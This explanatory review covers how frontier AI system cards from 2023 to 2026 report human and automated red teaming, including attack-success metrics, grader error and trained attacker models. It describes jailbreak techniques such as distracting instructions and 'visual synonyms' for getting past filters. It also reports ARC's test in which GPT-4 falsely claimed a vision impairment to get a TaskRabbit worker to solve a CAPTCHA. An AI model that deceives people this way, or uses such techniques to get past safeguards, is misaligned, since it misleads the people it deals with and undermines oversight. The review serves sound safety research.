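# Automated and human red teaming in frontier system cards, 2023 to 2026

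## What system cards report and what counts as automated red teaming

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its safety testing. Some developers call it a model card or a technical report. Part of the testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an assistant that reads the page follows them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published red-teaming results since 2023 for their most capable models, known as frontier models. People wrote most of the early attacks. Programs and other AI models now write many of them, which allows far more testing but makes the published figures harder to compare.

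### Who writes a card, and when

The idea of a system card goes back to a 2019 proposal for model cards by Mitchell and colleagues, which *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of AI documentation, still treats as the baseline. Current cards report the results of attacks alongside quite different kinds of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, covers the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, its skill at hacking and at AI research, its answers to harmful requests, its even-handedness on politics, and its conduct as an agent, meaning a model that operates software on a user's behalf.

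A card normally appears at release. OpenAI describes its cards as giving safety metrics "at launch", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, though the same article notes that some developers' reports came months late or not at all. Testing can continue after a first launch. OpenAI explains in its *deep research system card* that it tested the tool, which searches the web and writes reports, before releasing it to Pro subscribers, and then did "further human probing and automated testing" before widening access.

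Developers also update system cards after publishing them. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is an addendum to a longer card of May 2025, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda and updates for the GPT-6 family. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) corrected the figures for one coding test in the May card, a month after publishing the correct ones in the addendum. Anyone quoting a number from a card should probably note the version.

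The developer chooses the tests reported in a system card, runs most of them, decides what to publish and has a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 system card* is a typical example. It reports that OpenAI put the model through "our full suite of predeployment safety evaluations", with targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. That feedback covered real use, which is not the same as an independent safety test. A claim in a card is therefore the developer's own unless the card names an outside tester, who can then confirm or dispute it. Mentioning outside testing without naming the tester is not enough. For example, Anthropic adds to its account of Claude Opus 5.5's AI research skills that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination", but does not say who did the testing.

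No rule sets what a card must contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that, across 100 model cards, technical categories appear in more than 90%, while safety-critical ones often appear in fewer than 50%. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template with a short section on red teaming. The section covers whether any took place, whether it stopped at release, whether the testers were insiders or outside experts, how many there were, and which attack methods they tried. The same questions are useful when reading any card.

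### The parts of a red-team test

Every red-team test has a target (the model under attack), an attacker, a goal such as a particular harmful answer, a number of attempts, and a grader (the model, rule or person that decides whether an attack succeeded). The state of the safeguards also matters. These are protections around the model, such as classifiers that block harmful output, and don't include the model's own refusals.

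Developers usually report the result of a test as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attacks in which the target fails or the share of scenarios in which it fails within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare these rates when nothing justifies the comparison. Their running example is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. They point out that the term "attack success rate" is itself misleading, because most jailbreak studies measure the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A study can raise its rate by allowing more attempts at each goal.

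Goals can be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models appeared to fail between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

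Graders make mistakes too, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let α be the true rate at which the target fails, TPR the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models each fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, the measured rate is 46%, so the second model looks safer even though it fails just as often. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two different graders often marked a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

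A test run without safeguards measures what the model does by itself, while a test run with them measures something closer to what a user, malicious or not, would encounter. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a model's results before its protections are in place do not describe the finished product. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result reflects the model's own judgement and does not give the rate at which such requests succeed against the product.

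### Five levels of automation

The tests in system cards fall on a scale of five levels, according to who or what writes the attacks.

1. People write the attacks. They may be staff, crowdworkers or outside specialists, and they often judge the answers as well.
2. A machine grades the target's answers to a fixed prompt set, a list of test prompts that does not change in response to the target.
3. A model writes the attacks in advance. The prompts may be new and very numerous, but the target's answers have no influence on them.
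4. An attacker model adapts to the answers. It sends a prompt, reads the reply, and revises its approach.
5. A developer trains an attacker model for the task, adjusting its internal weights so that it succeeds more often. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a late example.

The scale ranks red teaming by how automated it is, not how effective it is. A skilled human tester at level 1 may well break a model that a weak attacker at level 5 cannot. Developers do not use these levels themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), for example, sorts the company's methods only into manual, automated and mixed.

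Automated red teaming starts at level 3, where a program or model writes or searches for the attacks. At level 2 only the grading is automated, so it is properly called automated evaluation. A level 2 test covers only weaknesses that its writers had already thought of, and a developer that trains its next model on similar prompts can raise the score without making the model any harder to attack in other ways. The test is still cheap to run, and because the prompts stay the same, developers can use it to check whether a new model does worse on a known problem. If a model writes a thousand attacks for one release, that test is at level 3, but if the developer reuses the same attacks unchanged for the next release, the second test is at level 2.

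A capability benchmark measures how well a model can perform a task when nobody is trying to make it fail, so it is not red teaming. System cards can obscure this difference because they report both kinds of result under headings such as "cyber". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on its cyber evaluations, where a higher score means a more capable model, whereas a higher attack success rate in a cyber jailbreak test would mean a weaker defence. Anthropic's influence-campaign test also measures capability, using a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to see how well the model could plan a covert operation if it did not refuse.

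### What repeated attempts do to a percentage

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten independent attempts and about 87% in a hundred. Two system cards could therefore report 2% and 87% for the same model because they count different numbers of attempts.

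Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in published work. One study reported that its jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. But the study counted the best of 392 answers per goal for the new method and only a single answer for the established one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested prompts with no jailbreak on a smaller Llama 2 model. These reached 83% when the researchers drew 50 answers to each prompt at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, though with a different grader.

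Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. The most common reason is that goals differ in difficulty. When they do, putting an average p into the formula overstates the result. Suppose the success rate is 4% per attempt for half the goals and zero for the rest, for an average of 2%. Over a hundred attempts per goal, the attacker reaches about 49% of the goals, while the formula gives 87%, because repetition doesn't help with the goals that have no chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the temperature. The single-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the best-of-49 rate climbed because more prompts had moved from no chance of success to a small one.

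An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because it learns from each refusal and its later attempts are better than its first. In a live product, the developer may also notice repeated attempts and close the account, which few test set-ups imitate. Grader errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers and its errors are independent, it will find at least one false "success" in about 63% of hundred-attempt runs against a model that never fails. The formula is best read as a warning against comparing rates measured over different numbers of attempts. A rate measured at the stated number of attempts is better evidence than one extrapolated from a single try.

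### Two studies from 2022

The methods in later cards have two main starting points in research, one with a machine as the attacker and one with people. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to generate questions for a chatbot also built on Gopher. A smaller classifier, trained to recognise offensive text, then picked out the chatbot's offensive answers.

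In the simplest version, which is level 3, the researchers gave the attacker one line, the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and had it generate half a million questions. The chatbot's reply was offensive 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures on questions that no person had written. The team then fed successful questions back to the attacker as examples, a step towards level 4. Finally, they trained the attacker, first on its own successes and then by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for more offensive replies. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept generating one successful question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The 40% rate therefore mostly measures that one weakness rather than the chatbot's general conduct.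 A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model restored some variety and produced questions about as difficult and diverse as those of paid human adversaries.

Perez and colleagues also used the method to test for other harms. Of the replies to the half-million questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. When the attacker asked for phone numbers 100,000 times, 3,206 replies contained one, including real helplines given out in the wrong context. In longer conversations, where the attacker saw each reply before writing the next line (level 4), offensive replies became more frequent over time. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in an earlier dataset of human attacks, so the method found some things that people had missed. A classifier for offensive language will not detect misinformation, and the researchers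 recommended the method as a complement to manual testing.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers as red teamers, who held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The resulting public dataset contains 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types: a plain model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer.

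The best-known finding from Ganguli and colleagues is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The RLHF trend appears in an automatic harmlessness score, which those models had been trained to do well on, but there was no clear trend in the workers' own ratings. Human grading was also inconsistent. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

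One result bears on the difference between levels 1 and 2. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the helpful-and-harmless prompt worked well as a safety measure. It made no discernible difference when people attacked the model, and Ganguli and colleagues thought the reason might be that the fixed prompts were less adversarial.

About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them filled in a template repeatedly to earn more per hour. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. When a worker asked for bomb-making instructions, neither the worker nor the reviewers could necessarily tell whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge, and left a direct comparison of human and automated attackers to future work.

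## 2023: human experts lead the testing

Ganguli and colleagues had suggested bringing in outside specialists, and OpenAI began doing so at about the time their paper came out. It started recruiting experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is the earliest of four documents from that year that set the pattern for later cards. Anthropic and Meta followed in July with accounts of Claude 2 and Llama 2, and Google in December with a report on Gemini 1.0. In these accounts, people carry out the attacks and automation is used mostly to score the results.

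### GPT-4 and its outside experts

More than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, healthcare, education, economics and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI chose people who had already studied or worked on these risks. It acknowledges that this favoured testers with a lot of higher education or industry experience, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably also favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

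OpenAI guessed which areas carried the most risk, had the experts test them, added protections, and tested again. The experts used early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished protections. The card compares GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version for release. Many of the most alarming findings concern GPT-4-early, which the public never used. OpenAI left out the base model, which only predicts the next word of a text, because the experts had trouble getting it to show anything of interest. OpenAI warns that it picked the printed examples to illustrate particular dangers, so they don't show how often the model failed.

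OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, gives the detailed findings. Testers examined nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons risks. They chose a set of questions and researched them with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the work, in some cases by several hours, without making the answers less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and errors were more common in long answers. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to build such a weapon but could make obscure public information easier to find. OpenAI does not give the number of questions or testers, so it is hard to treat the comparison as more than informed expert judgement.

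Outside cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft convincing phishing emails if the tester supplied background on the victim. On disinformation, the testing suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. One tester connected the model to chemistry tools and a supplier's catalogue, and the model found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless starting point, but OpenAI notes that the same process could work for dangerous compounds. This risk comes from combining the model with tools, so a tester who only chatted with the model would probably have missed it.

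In the best-known test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task. This finding is limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which had a longer memory for text and solved problems better. OpenAI accepts that a reliable judgement of the released model would need both fine-tuning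 and access to the final version.

Some of this work measured capability, so it was not red teaming in the strict sense. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it was using the term loosely, to include stress testing and boundary testing, and that it was looking for clearer words to avoid "false assurances".

In response to the experts' findings, OpenAI collected extra training data to make GPT-4 refuse requests about synthesising dangerous chemicals. In one example in the report, the early version answered such a request with a set of steps, and the launch version refused. OpenAI also trained new classifiers to detect misuse and used the experts' findings to decide which automatic tests to build. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, but acknowledged that jailbreaks existed. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 later in 2023, its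 *GPTV System Card* again reported expert findings, alongside lessons from early users such as Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people with poor sight.

### Claude 2 and the biology sessions

Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the announcement of 11 July, mentions "extensive red-teaming" but does not describe the testers, give their number, or list the risks they probed. Its only safety figure comes from an automatically scored test, discussed below. Anthropic had published its large study of crowdworkers the year before, so inexperience with human testing does not explain the brevity.

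Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave a fuller account fifteen days later. Over six months, Anthropic staff had spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, testing whether a model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. The experts first helped define what would be dangerous, since causing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information rather than one alarming sentence. They then learned to converse with and jailbreak the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that protects the public product. The crowdworkers Anthropic had used the year before lacked the knowledge for this work.

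The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas of biology but more common in some. Larger models seemed to be more capable. Anthropic thought the present effect on a would-be attacker was "likely small", but expected it to become serious within two or three years if nobody acted. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this judgement. The post doesn't name the model, so its findings may not be about Claude 2.

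The sessions led Anthropic to adjust its training, which helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and to add classifier-based filters, which made it harder to extract a whole chain of expert information. Anthropic wrote that both changes were already in its public model. It also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models, but the questions and answers were sensitive, so it could share them only with trusted partners.

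The post also attributes interest in such work that summer to commitments announced at the White House, which Anthropic had joined on 21 July. They included internal and external security testing, with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the main concerns, but did not require developers to describe every test with every release. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, for an update later that year, covers the model's handling of long documents and its honesty, but not red teaming. Anthropic explained that the update was not a new base model and was similar to Claude 2 in most other respects.

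### Llama 2 and violations per hour

Meta could do less than the other developers to fix problems after release. It let people download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers, where Meta could not monitor conversations or add filters, so any weakness the testers missed would remain in every copy.

The paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes a series of exercises involving over 350 people in total, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors. Only some of them were specialists. The specialists' fields overlapped with those of OpenAI's experts but also included election fraud, civil rights, software engineering and creative writing. Meta also ran specific tests of whether the models could help someone produce weapons. It found that early models often gave unsafe answers without noting any problem with them. Early models that resisted a direct request usually complied when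 the tester added distracting instructions.

Meta used these findings to make later versions safer, and it measured the progress in a way that GPT-4's card had not. It defined a quantity γ (gamma) as the average number of prompts, per person per hour, that drew a violating response. If everyone works for the same length of time, this is

γ = violating prompts found ÷ (people × hours).

As an invented example, suppose 25 testers work for four hours each and find 150 prompts that make the model break its rules. That is 150 violations in 100 hours, so γ is 1.5 violations per hour, or one every 40 minutes. If the same team finds 50 in the next version in the same time, γ falls to 0.5, or one every two hours. The paper calls γ the model's robustness, which is confusing because a lower value means a more robust model. Meta expected robustness to keep improving with further rounds.

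Unlike an attack success rate, γ measures an attacker's effort by accounting for how long attempts take. In the example, a γ of 1.5 corresponds to a success rate of 5% if testers send 30 prompts an hour, and 15% if they send 10. The hourly figure is arguably more useful for deciding whether a casual user is likely to get a harmful answer in an evening.

The measure also depends heavily on the testers. Those who already know a model's weak points will find more violations per hour, and tired or unskilled ones will find fewer, so a fall in γ between rounds could come from a change of team. Because the measure counts prompts, a tester who finds one weakness and rewords the same request twenty times can score twenty violations. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers had done much the same. The count does not distinguish a rude remark from instructions for a weapon. An hourly rate also means little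 for an automated attacker, because its owner can launch more attacks per hour by running more computers.

Meta tracked a second figure that avoids some of these problems. For each new release candidate, it reran the prompts that had beaten earlier models and measured the share that no longer worked. The prompts stay the same, so the comparison doesn't depend on who the testers are or how skilled they are. But a high score shows only that Meta had fixed known failures, and Meta still needed a new round of human attacks to find others.

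### Gemini 1.0

Google's report *Gemini* (2023) describes a different division of work. Specialist teams inside Google attacked the models, covering the company's safety policies and security. Separate groups of outside experts stress-tested the models to find blind spots. Throughout training, Google also ran "development evaluations" with its own tests and public academic benchmarks to guide improvements. The description mentions Gemini Advanced, a 2024 product, so it probably comes from a revision of the December 2023 report.

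Google describes these outside groups by role, gives no headcount in its overview, and promises to publish key findings in later reports. The groups look similar to OpenAI's experts, but Google uses "red teaming" only for attacks by its internal teams, so counts of "red teamers" in the two documents would not be comparable. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has a separate section on automated red teaming, which the overview of safety tests for the first Gemini did not.

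### What the machines did

Human attacks like these belong at level 1 of the five-level scale. The machines of 2023 had narrower jobs, and in GPT-4's case one of the most important was in training, before any final test. OpenAI used what it called rule-based reward models, which were copies of GPT-4 with instructions to act as classifiers. The process had three steps:

1. GPT-4 answered a training prompt, such as a request for illegal advice.
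2. The classifier received the answer, usually with the prompt, and a set of rules written by people. It sorted the answer into a category: for example, a good refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer that was not a refusal.
3. The training process rewarded GPT-4 according to the category. On harmful requests a refusal earned the reward, while on requests known to be safe GPT-4 earned it by not refusing.

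Without the second kind of reward, a model that refused everything would score very well. The classifier judged answers but did not write new prompts in response to them, so the system had no attacker and was neither red teaming nor a release test. If placed on the scale, it would be closest to level 2.

OpenAI's release tests were fully at level 2. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech and advice on self-harm or illicit acts, then used classifiers and human analysis to judge the replies, so that it could compare versions quickly during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed policy on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

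The 82% is a relative fall, so it could describe a drop from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. It doesn't measure how well the model would resist a person who kept changing the question. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on requests for harmful content much like those in its tests, which alone would raise the score.

Claude 2's automated test was of the same type, though Anthropic called it an "internal red-teaming evaluation". A program scored the model's answers to a large set of harmful prompts, and staff regularly checked the results by hand. Anthropic reports that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. This could mean it gave half as many harmful answers or twice as many harmless ones, though the second would be impossible if Claude 1.3 had been harmless more than half the time. The announcement does not give the underlying rates or the number of prompts.

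Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a likely forerunner. Researchers trained a language model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of how harmful a conversation was, then used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. They warned that the scores might be poorly calibrated because workers graded differently. An automatic grader trained on such ratings learns people's inconsistencies along with their judgement, which is a good reason for the manual checks on Claude 2.

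Meta's retesting of old prompts on new versions of Llama 2 also fits level 2, although people had found those prompts at level 1.

### Why attacker models were missing

Perez and colleagues had published a working attacker model in 2022, and the developers knew of the idea. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote that "some have explored red teaming language models using language models", but did not say whether it had tried this itself. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey from August 2023, already described the method as fully automated. In their accounts of their testing, the developers do not explain why they reported no release tests with such an attacker, so any explanation has to be inferred.

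Developers probably relied on human experts because they lacked a suitable automated grader. An attacker model needs a signal that shows when it has succeeded. Perez and colleagues had a classifier for offensive language, but nobody had shown that a classifier could judge whether a plan for a weapon was sound. OpenAI says it used experts partly because they let it test high-risk areas "which require niche expertise to evaluate". Anthropic's biologists had to spend time defining what counted as dangerous before they could measure it. Automating the attack on such questions would have produced many answers that a person still had to read.

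This is only part of the explanation, because hate speech and toxic language already had usable classifiers, and an attacker model could have tested for those. The field's immaturity may be another part. The most aggressive attacker in the 2022 study kept repeating one trick, so its results would have been weak support for a claim about a whole product. Red teaming language models was also a new profession. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) drew on interviews with 28 people who attacked these models. They came from many kinds of work, partly because formal red teams "barely existed". Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* adds that robust and reliable tests were difficult to build, which would have made a developer cautious about basing a release decision on a new one.

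Developers may also have used attacker models without reporting it. In *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, an undated statement of its practices, Anthropic cites its research on evaluations written by models and explains that it uses such tests to check whether its safety measures work against persuasion and manipulation. The statement doesn't describe an attacker that adapts to a target or tie the tests to the release of Claude 2, but it does show that the release documents are an incomplete record of the company's testing.

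Later researchers ran automated attacks on some of the same models and found failures that the fixed tests had missed. Meta had reported that the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave toxic answers to 0% of a standard set of prompts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an automated search that favours unfamiliar prompts. It found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from that model. The two results are compatible because Meta's 0% applied only to the standard set.

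*HarmBench* (2024) allows a rough comparison of automated attacks with human-written jailbreaks. On the largest Llama 2 chat model, the strongest automated method succeeded 37.5% of the time and the human-written jailbreaks 2.2%. The gap depends partly on which automated method is used, since several others scored under 5%. The strongest method also uses the model's weights, which Meta had published. Anthropic had not published the weights of Claude 2, and the best automated result on that model was 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the human-written jailbreaks.

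*HarmBench* did not test a specialist who reads each answer and changes approach, so these figures do not show that automated methods beat the experts of 2023. The human-written jailbreaks it tested are a poor substitute for such a specialist. On the two larger Llama 2 models, they did slightly worse than simply asking for the harmful content, which succeeded 2.8% of the time on both.

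## 2024: human findings become automated tests

Expert testing is slow and expensive, and developers have to check for old failures again each time they retrain a model. In 2024 they increasingly turned human findings into automated tests, which were cheaper and could be rerun on every new model.

### From a finding to a test

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in their white paper of November 2024. The process has roughly four steps:

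1. A tester finds a failure and records the prompt, the answer, the type of risk and how serious it seems.
2. OpenAI decides whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, staff must write one or change how they want the model to behave.
3. Staff collect the prompts into a data set. Sometimes a language model adds variations.
4. A grader, such as a classifier that applies written rules, scores each new model's answers to the set.

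The finished test is at level 2 of the five-level scale. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, went through all four steps. Testers found gaps in its defences against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more. In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the image generator. A GPT-4 classifier could check whether that language model had refused the request or made it acceptable, so the test only had to judge text, which is easier than judging images.

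Sometimes developers reuse only the idea behind a human finding when they build an automated test. GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and numbers. OpenAI then built new tests of whether GPT-4 could disguise a text so that a second model could recover it.

Tests made from old failures tend to overstate the next model's improvement. A prompt enters the test set because it worked once, sometimes by luck. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts that each have a 20% chance of success. About 200 will work and go into the set. If the developer reruns those 200 on the same model, only about 40 will work again, and the developer could report that it had fixed 80% of the failures even though the model hadn't changed.

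Meta's figures for Llama 2 may include some of this effect. Meta reports in *Llama 2* that each new version resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked against earlier versions. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because human testers also found violations less often with new attacks. On the smallest model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 violations per tester per hour.

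### GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4o can listen and speak, which created risks that OpenAI's text tests did not cover. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, describes a campaign with more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June in four phases:

- Ten people tried early versions that accepted speech and text, in single exchanges.
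- Thirty people tested versions with the first safety measures, which also accepted images, in longer conversations.
- Sixty-five people tested candidates for release with improved protections.
- Sixty-five people tested the final candidates in the iPhone app, talking to the model in real time as a customer would.

These numbers add up to 170, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase. OpenAI was still running external tests of the version for developers when it published the card.

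One finding with no equivalent in text was that GPT-4o, on rare occasions, unintentionally began imitating the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few approved voices and added a classifier that checks the audio output and stops it if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own test, the classifier detected every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages.

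Other tests compared an early version of GPT-4o with the released one. When a user asked the model to identify a speaker from the voice alone, the early version refused 83% of the time and the released one 98%. OpenAI also tested requests that the model should answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, and the score rose from 70% to 83%. When asked about a speaker's personal traits, the model should refuse to guess at some, such as intelligence, but may cautiously describe others, such as accent. It handled these questions correctly 60% of the time at first and 84% at release.

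OpenAI also reused the safety tests it had built for text. Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, converted each written prompt to speech, GPT-4o replied, and a grader scored a transcript of the reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe content in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the spoken ones. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to audio, which seems fair, although failures to avoid unsafe content rose from 5% to 7%.

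OpenAI acknowledges that the method has limits. The synthesiser can misread a prompt, and it handles equations and code poorly. Its speech also lacks the background noise and overlapping voices of real speech, so the converted tests provide little information about how the model behaves in those conditions. OpenAI's testing had already turned up anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. A separate test found no such weakening across 27 different English-speaking voices, but it did not vary the recording conditions.

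OpenAI used the same approach later in 2024 for o1, a family of models that reason at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's announcement of the two November papers, outside testers examined o1's resistance to jailbreaks, its handling of prompts about planning real-world attacks, its use in the natural sciences and its skill at AI research. Ahmad and colleagues mention that scientists also assessed how well it could write protocols for biological experiments. The announcement includes no scores and does not list the jailbreaks the testers tried. OpenAI later combined this type of expert testing with automated searches for jailbreaks.

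### What OpenAI left to people

The white paper assigns human testers the work for which no good test exists yet. They explore new abilities such as speech, judge answers that require knowledge of medicine, law or a region's politics, and look for ways around new protections. For instance, testers of OpenAI's image generators got past the filter for sexual content with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like something prohibited. Ahmad and colleagues add that outsiders make the results more credible because they have less of a stake in the outcome.

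Automation handles repetitive, high-volume testing. Ahmad and colleagues hope it will direct human testers to the most valuable areas and reduce the time they spend reading harmful material, which can cause psychological harm. They also expect human testing to become harder as models learn more, because testers will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

This is a sensible division, but the evidence for it is OpenAI's own experience. The white paper does not compare people and machines on the same task. It also presents the boundary as temporary, since OpenAI chooses between manual testing and an established test based on how mature the available tests are.

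### Training an attacker to vary its attacks

The second November paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), addresses a problem seen in Perez and colleagues' 2022 work, where the most aggressive attacker found one successful question and kept repeating it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, explain that an attacker trained only to succeed is not rewarded for trying anything else. An attacker that works from a prompt without such training produces varied attacks, but they almost never work. The researchers therefore used one model to generate many different goals and trained another to achieve them.

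The researchers generated goals for the automated attacker in two ways. First, they gave a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more, each with a criterion for success. If the goal is to make the target persuade the user to exercise daily, the criterion is that the answer urges daily exercise. Second, they had a language model write goals and criteria based on prompts from a public Anthropic data set, in which human red teamers had tried to get unsafe answers. These goals therefore drew on earlier human findings.

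The attacker received a goal and a crude example of an attack, and wrote its own version. Its reward was the product of four scores:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(variety) × R(length).

- R(success) comes from a grader model, which reads the target's answer and estimates the probability that it meets the criterion. For jailbreaks this counts for half the score. The other half comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text.
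- R(example) is higher when the attack stays close to the example. The examples differ from goal to goal, so this keeps the attacks from all becoming alike. It applies only to the first attempt at each goal.
- R(variety) applies to the later attempts. The attacker tries each goal five times in training, learns after each attempt whether it worked, and must then write something different.
- R(length) favours short attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem varied by adding irrelevant words.

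Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a very low score on another. Leaving the other two scores aside, an attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety gets 0.09, while one with 0.6 for each gets 0.36.

Measuring variety took some care. A program can convert a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two attacks with the same goal will look alike on this measure simply because they share a subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that lined up with the goals and treated the remainder as the attack's style. If s(t) is the style of attempt t, the score for the newest attempt T is

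R(variety) = 1 − the highest similarity between s(T) and any earlier s(t).

A new attack that is worded much like an earlier one scores close to zero, and one with a quite different approach scores higher.

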